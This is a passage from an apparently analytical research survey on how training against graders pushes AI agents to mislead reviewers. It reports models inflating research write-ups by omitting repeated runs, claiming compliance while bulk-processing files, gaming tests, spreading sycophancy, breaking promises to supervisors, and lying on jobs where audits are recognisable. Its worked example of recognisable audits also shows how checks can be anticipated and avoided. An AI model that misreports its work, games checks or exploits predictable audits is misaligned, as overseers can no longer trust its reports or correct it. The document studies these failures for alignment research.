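The choice of receiver mattered more than the training. A single message from the untrained small model moved Mistral-7B by 1.21 points, about three times as far as the trained model moved Llama in three rounds. A developer who tested a model's persuasiveness on only one simulated grader could easily get a misleading result.

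Cheng and You describe their setup as Bayesian persuasion and report that the models behaved roughly as that theory predicts. For example, persuasion tended to work better when the receiver started with medium to high confidence in the claim. But the setup matches the theory only loosely, because the sender didn't announce a reporting policy that the receiver could take into account. The scores measure how far the receiver moved from its starting position, not from what it would have believed under full disclosure, so they are not persuasion gains in the sense used for the coding agent. Many of the debates had no agreed answer, so it is hard to tell whether persuasion made the receiver's views more or less accurate.

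People took part only to check the simulation. Forty-five participants read 149 conversations and judged whether the receiver had changed its position in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. They generally found that it had, but no one tested whether the arguments would have persuaded the participants.

### Research write-ups and work reports

Developers also use finished models for work that people then have to assess. Wei and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 5 used misaligned strategies to get better prices from its suppliers in Vending-Bench 2, a test in which models run a simulated business. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, models wrote reports about their own research.

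*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for training language models, giving each 3,000 GPU-hours. The goal was to match the improvement from a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of that improvement, adjusted for its slower training, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

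Both write-ups nevertheless reported inflated results. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs will be about 1.2 points above the average. The models' records show that both recognised the problem and went ahead. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model with higher scores. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's left them out.

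The models also described the new methods in detail without making clear how little these contributed, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye note that this part of the write-ups wasn't directly untrue. In the terms used for the coding agent, the models withheld some evidence and framed the rest. Because they omitted runs, readers also face the earlier problem of not knowing how many times a test was repeated.

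Human researchers found the problems by checking the submissions and reading the models' records. They couldn't tell how far the behaviour reflected intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. The test shows that capable models sometimes write misleading reports without being assigned a strategic role. Because it didn't vary how the models had been trained, it can't establish that a reward for convincing graders caused the overstatement.

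Graders who see only a model's report have much less evidence to judge by. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) asked six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to open a set of files one at a time. None did so in any of 60 sessions under the default instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and then processed the files in bulk. Nine people who read only the models' text identified none of the 15 sessions in their sample in which a model had followed the procedure. Shin attributes the behaviour to training that rewards what a model writes and ignores what it does, but these sessions don't test that explanation. Removing the bulk-processing tools raised compliance from zero to 75 percent without any change in training.

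## Which assumptions hold for trained models

To win approval for 60 percent of its jobs, the coding agent must know which programs are broken and pass off exactly three in seven of those as working. A trained language model is unlikely to be that precise. Models in training depart from the theorems' assumptions in several ways, some of which help the grader and some the agent.

### Training finds only some of the profitable reports

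The theorems assume that the agent finds the most rewarding policy, but training can reinforce only what the model tries. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation word for word. Qwen2-7B, which produced it about 3.5 percent of the time at the start, made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5 percent and never learned it. Partial credit for near misses removes much of this obstacle, so training with a sufficiently detailed reward can teach a model behaviour that it almost never showed before.

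A pass/fail grade gives no reward for a report that nearly convinces the reviewer, while a grade equal to the reviewer's posterior belief rewards every gain in persuasiveness. Finer grades shrink the gain from persuasion when the grader knows the reporting policy, but they may make misleading reports easier for training to find when the grader doesn't. Wei and colleagues used a grade of this finer kind, the juror's probability of convicting, as a reward.

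Developers also commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Under the objective that Clay and colleagues describe, the best policy uses report r with probability proportional to

p₀(r) × e^(R(r)/c)

where p₀(r) is the report's starting probability, R(r) is its reward, and a larger c means a heavier penalty. Suppose again that, on a broken job, a shortened log earns 1 and the complete log earns 0. The best policy then shortens the log this often:

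| Starting frequency | c = 1 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 5% | 96% |

A heavy penalty keeps rare tricks rare, but even then the shortened log becomes more common than it was.

Models also differ in what they learn. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the same kind of training taught some models to cheat but not others. The cheating carried over to harder programming problems, though at lower rates than on easier ones. Habits can also spread to settings where they aren't rewarded. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model only to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, and training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming code from 4.2 to 28.3 percent.

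A model can take advantage of its grader without understanding it. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) collected 441 pairs of plans that a model had written for the same prompt, where a simulator had rewarded only one plan in each pair. The model couldn't reliably tell which plan the simulator would reward.

Incomplete search weakens the incentive to shape a grader's beliefs in practice, because the agent earns less than the theorems allow. But an agent may also carry a habit of misleading graders into settings where the persuasion gain is zero. The gain therefore limits how much an agent can earn from selective reporting, but not how often a trained model misleads.

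### Honesty and predicting the grader

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a range of motives that can lead to the same rewarded behaviour, from pursuing reward for its own sake to pursuing some almost arbitrary long-term goal. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that models which behave identically in training may act very differently in deployment, and that the original account leaves out how reflection could change a system's motives.

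Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, apply this problem to honesty. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Its developers train it to answer questions about the diamond, using only cases simple enough for people to judge with confidence. The system may become a "direct translator", which reports what it knows, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the video would conclude. Both give the same answers in training, but their answers differ when a thief puts a fake diamond in front of the camera.

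Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give this problem a formal treatment. They represent the agent's beliefs as a causal model of its environment, which can differ from the true one. An answer is truthful if it matches the state. An answer y is honest if, for every alternative ŷ,

P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | observations)

where Y is the state and P_A is probability according to the agent's own model. An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess. In their example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time. A referee who follows a mistaken linesman is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct call.

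Honesty and truthfulness coincide when the agent has enough information and a good enough model. The proof builds on an earlier theorem that an agent performing almost optimally under a wide range of changes to its environment must have an almost correct causal model of it. If the agent's observations determine the state, the true model assigns the right answer a probability of 1. An accurate enough model assigns that answer more than 1/2, so the agent's best guess is right. The result covers almost all environments in which the agent's answer affects only its reward.

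Suppose a grader who is never wrong gives a reward of 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. An agent that thinks a program has a 0.7 chance of being correct expects a reward of 0.7 for answering "correct" and 0.3 for answering "broken", so it maximizes its expected reward by giving its honest best guess. Random grading errors don't change this. If the grader reverses a tenth of its verdicts at random, the expected rewards become 0.66 and 0.34.

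Predictable grading errors change which behaviour earns the most reward. In one example, a reviewer judges a program correct exactly when its imperfect test log is clean. The agent knows the state and earns 1 whenever its answer matches the reviewer's verdict. Of 100 jobs, 27 are correct with a clean log and 56 are broken with a failing log, so an honest agent matches the reviewer 83 times. An agent that predicts the verdict from the log matches it every time. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an "evaluation simulator". They prove that if the grader makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that fully maximises the reward is an evaluation simulator.

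Perfect feedback in training doesn't rule out this outcome. Suppose the developers train only on the 83 jobs where the log is right. An agent that reports the truth and an agent that predicts the reviewer both get the full reward on all of them, and differ only on the other 17. The impossibility theorem is based on the same idea. If the grader would make mistakes somewhere outside training, a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally successful agents may produce the evaluation simulator. So no method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent.

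The theorem doesn't show that an evaluation simulator is the likely result. Actual training methods favour some solutions over others, and developers who could read an agent's beliefs from its internal activity could reward honesty more directly. Researchers disagree about whether developers can make training reliably favour the honest agent. As grounds for optimism, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of its errors. The strong models still copied other errors, and Harris and colleagues expect simple, systematic errors such as sycophancy to be the hardest to avoid.

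Christiano and colleagues consider adding harder cases to the training data. For the coding agent, an engineer could plant bugs that a reviewer would miss and label the programs correctly. This would penalise an agent that imitates the reviewer, but an agent that imitates a more thorough reviewer, who checks for every bug the engineer could have planted, would still earn full reward. That agent would fail on bugs that no engineer would think of.

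Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, to reward answers that vary more with the details of what the system knows. A simulator can also pass this test by using those details as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit what the grader can see.

Harris and colleagues try to use a model's ability to predict its grader. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. Agreeing with a wrong answer earned a reward between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the grader, while correcting it earned 1. The prompt described how suggestible the grader was. The researchers then tested the model with a description of a grader stricter than any it had trained with, so the rewards didn't determine how it would respond. It wrongly agreed 21.6 percent of the time, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without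 the descriptions. Only six of nine runs learned to respond to the description, and the other three stayed sycophantic.

Højmark and colleagues found that o3 grew more sensitive to its grader during an OpenAI training run without safety training, and that this also affected its honesty. They trained saved versions of the model on invented documents in which its grader rewarded one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if the grader supposedly rewarded finishing tasks, and 9 percent if it supposedly rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. All of this evidence comes from one run, and in some of the other tests the increase in sensitivity was small or uncertain.

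Uncertainty about what the agent has learned doesn't change the incentive during training, but it makes later behaviour harder to predict. A proper scoring rule doesn't remove that difficulty. As Friedl and colleagues note, it rewards honesty where someone applies it, but developers also want honest answers when nobody is rewarding honesty. An agent that simulates the evaluation would still give people the conclusions they would have reached themselves.

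### States that nobody listed

The persuasion models assume that the agent and the grader share a list of possible states. In a 2022 forum discussion about applying Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to AI, the researcher Eric Neyman objected that someone has to draw up this list in advance. He acknowledged that a list for one question needs to include only what bears on that question, but he still expected drawing one up to be impossible in most cases.

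The reply works better for the coding agent than Neyman suggests. If the grade depends only on the probability that a program is correct, two states, "correct" and "broken", are enough. The concave closure then gives the agent's highest possible reward, no matter how many details the two states cover, as long as the grader knows the policy and applies Bayes' rule.

Agents have a stronger incentive to withhold information about failures that the reviewer has never considered. Suppose a program passes every test but also sends users' data to an outside server. A reviewer who hasn't thought of this won't treat silence about it as bad news, so the unravelling that forces agents to show their logs never begins. Neyman suggested penalising the agent heavily for refusing to reveal the state, but someone has to notice the omission before they can penalise it.

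The agent may also describe the world in different terms from the human who grades it. Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that records what occupies each point in space, while its owner only wants to know whether a diamond is in the vault. Translation is easy in that case, but when the agent's concepts have no human equivalent, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be. Friedl and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent and the human use the same variables. Without that assumption, the agent's reports become harder to predict, but its incentive to shape the human's beliefs could become stronger or weaker.

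### An agent that doesn't know the truth

An agent with less information gains less from choosing what to report. Suppose the coding agent knows only what the imperfect test log shows. Its best policy is to report success on every job with a clean log and on about a quarter of those with a failing log. The grader's posterior after a report of success is then exactly 0.5, and the agent gets approval 55 percent of the time. Always showing the log would get approval 41 percent of the time, so selective reporting gains the agent about 14 percentage points, compared with 30 for an agent that knows the true state.

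Some remedies are also less useful when an agent doesn't know that its claims are false. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, an agent is honest when it repeats a claim it invented but believes, as some of the prosecutors in Wei and colleagues' experiment may have done. Questioning such an agent won't expose the error, and rewarding it for stating its beliefs won't correct them. Checking its claims against the facts still works, because training can make false claims less frequent whether or not the agent knows they are false.

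Training can also make a mistaken claim more frequent if graders find it convincing. The agent's ignorance therefore weakens its incentive to select evidence, but it also makes false reports harder to predict from what the agent knows.

### Checks that the agent can see coming

Audits deter lying on every job only if the agent can't tell which jobs the reviewer will check. Capable models can sometimes recognise when someone is evaluating them. Auditing at a fixed rate, regardless of what the agent reports, doesn't help if the agent can identify the audited jobs in some other way.

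With a gain of 1 from a false report and a penalty of 4 for getting caught, the reviewer needs to audit at least 20 percent of reports of success. Suppose it audits 25 percent, but some feature of the job, such as an unusual file name, appears in 80 percent of audited jobs and only 20 percent of the others. When the feature is missing, the chance of an audit is

(0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8) ≈ 0.08

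This is too low to deter a false report on the 65 percent of jobs that lack the feature. To deter lying on those jobs too, the reviewer would have to audit half of all reports of success. If the feature identified audited jobs perfectly, the reviewer would have to audit every one. Recognisable audits therefore strengthen the incentive to lie on the jobs least likely to be audited, and the audits may find almost nothing wrong.

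### A grader who changes during training

A fixed reward model keeps rewarding an exploit throughout training, but developers can retrain the reward model or add penalties when they find the trained model exploiting it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tests a method that adds penalties during training. The rarer exploits disappeared within a few training steps, and the method then removed their penalties. The most common ones persisted at low rates until the end of training. Without any penalties, a single pattern could spread to most of the model's responses.

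Retraining the reward model is useful only if the new data contain information the old data lacked, such as which of the coding agent's programs worked. A clean log then no longer wins approval, which weakens the agent's incentive to shape reviewers' beliefs. If reviewers don't know that the agent has learned to produce clean logs for most of its broken programs, a reward model fitted to their new judgements repeats their mistake. Retraining only on reviewers' current opinions may just change which reports are rewarded.

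The agent still faces a fixed reward model between updates. Lin and Chen proved a limit for learning graders that keeps the coding agent near 60 percent approval, but the limit doesn't apply if developers update the reward model too rarely to keep its regret low.

How quickly an agent adapts to a new grader also depends on whether it is reward-seeking, and training that rewards exploits may make models more reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues compared the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 with versions of each that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. They measured how far beliefs about the grader's preferences changed the models' choice between two equally good coding styles. Learning to cheat raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.
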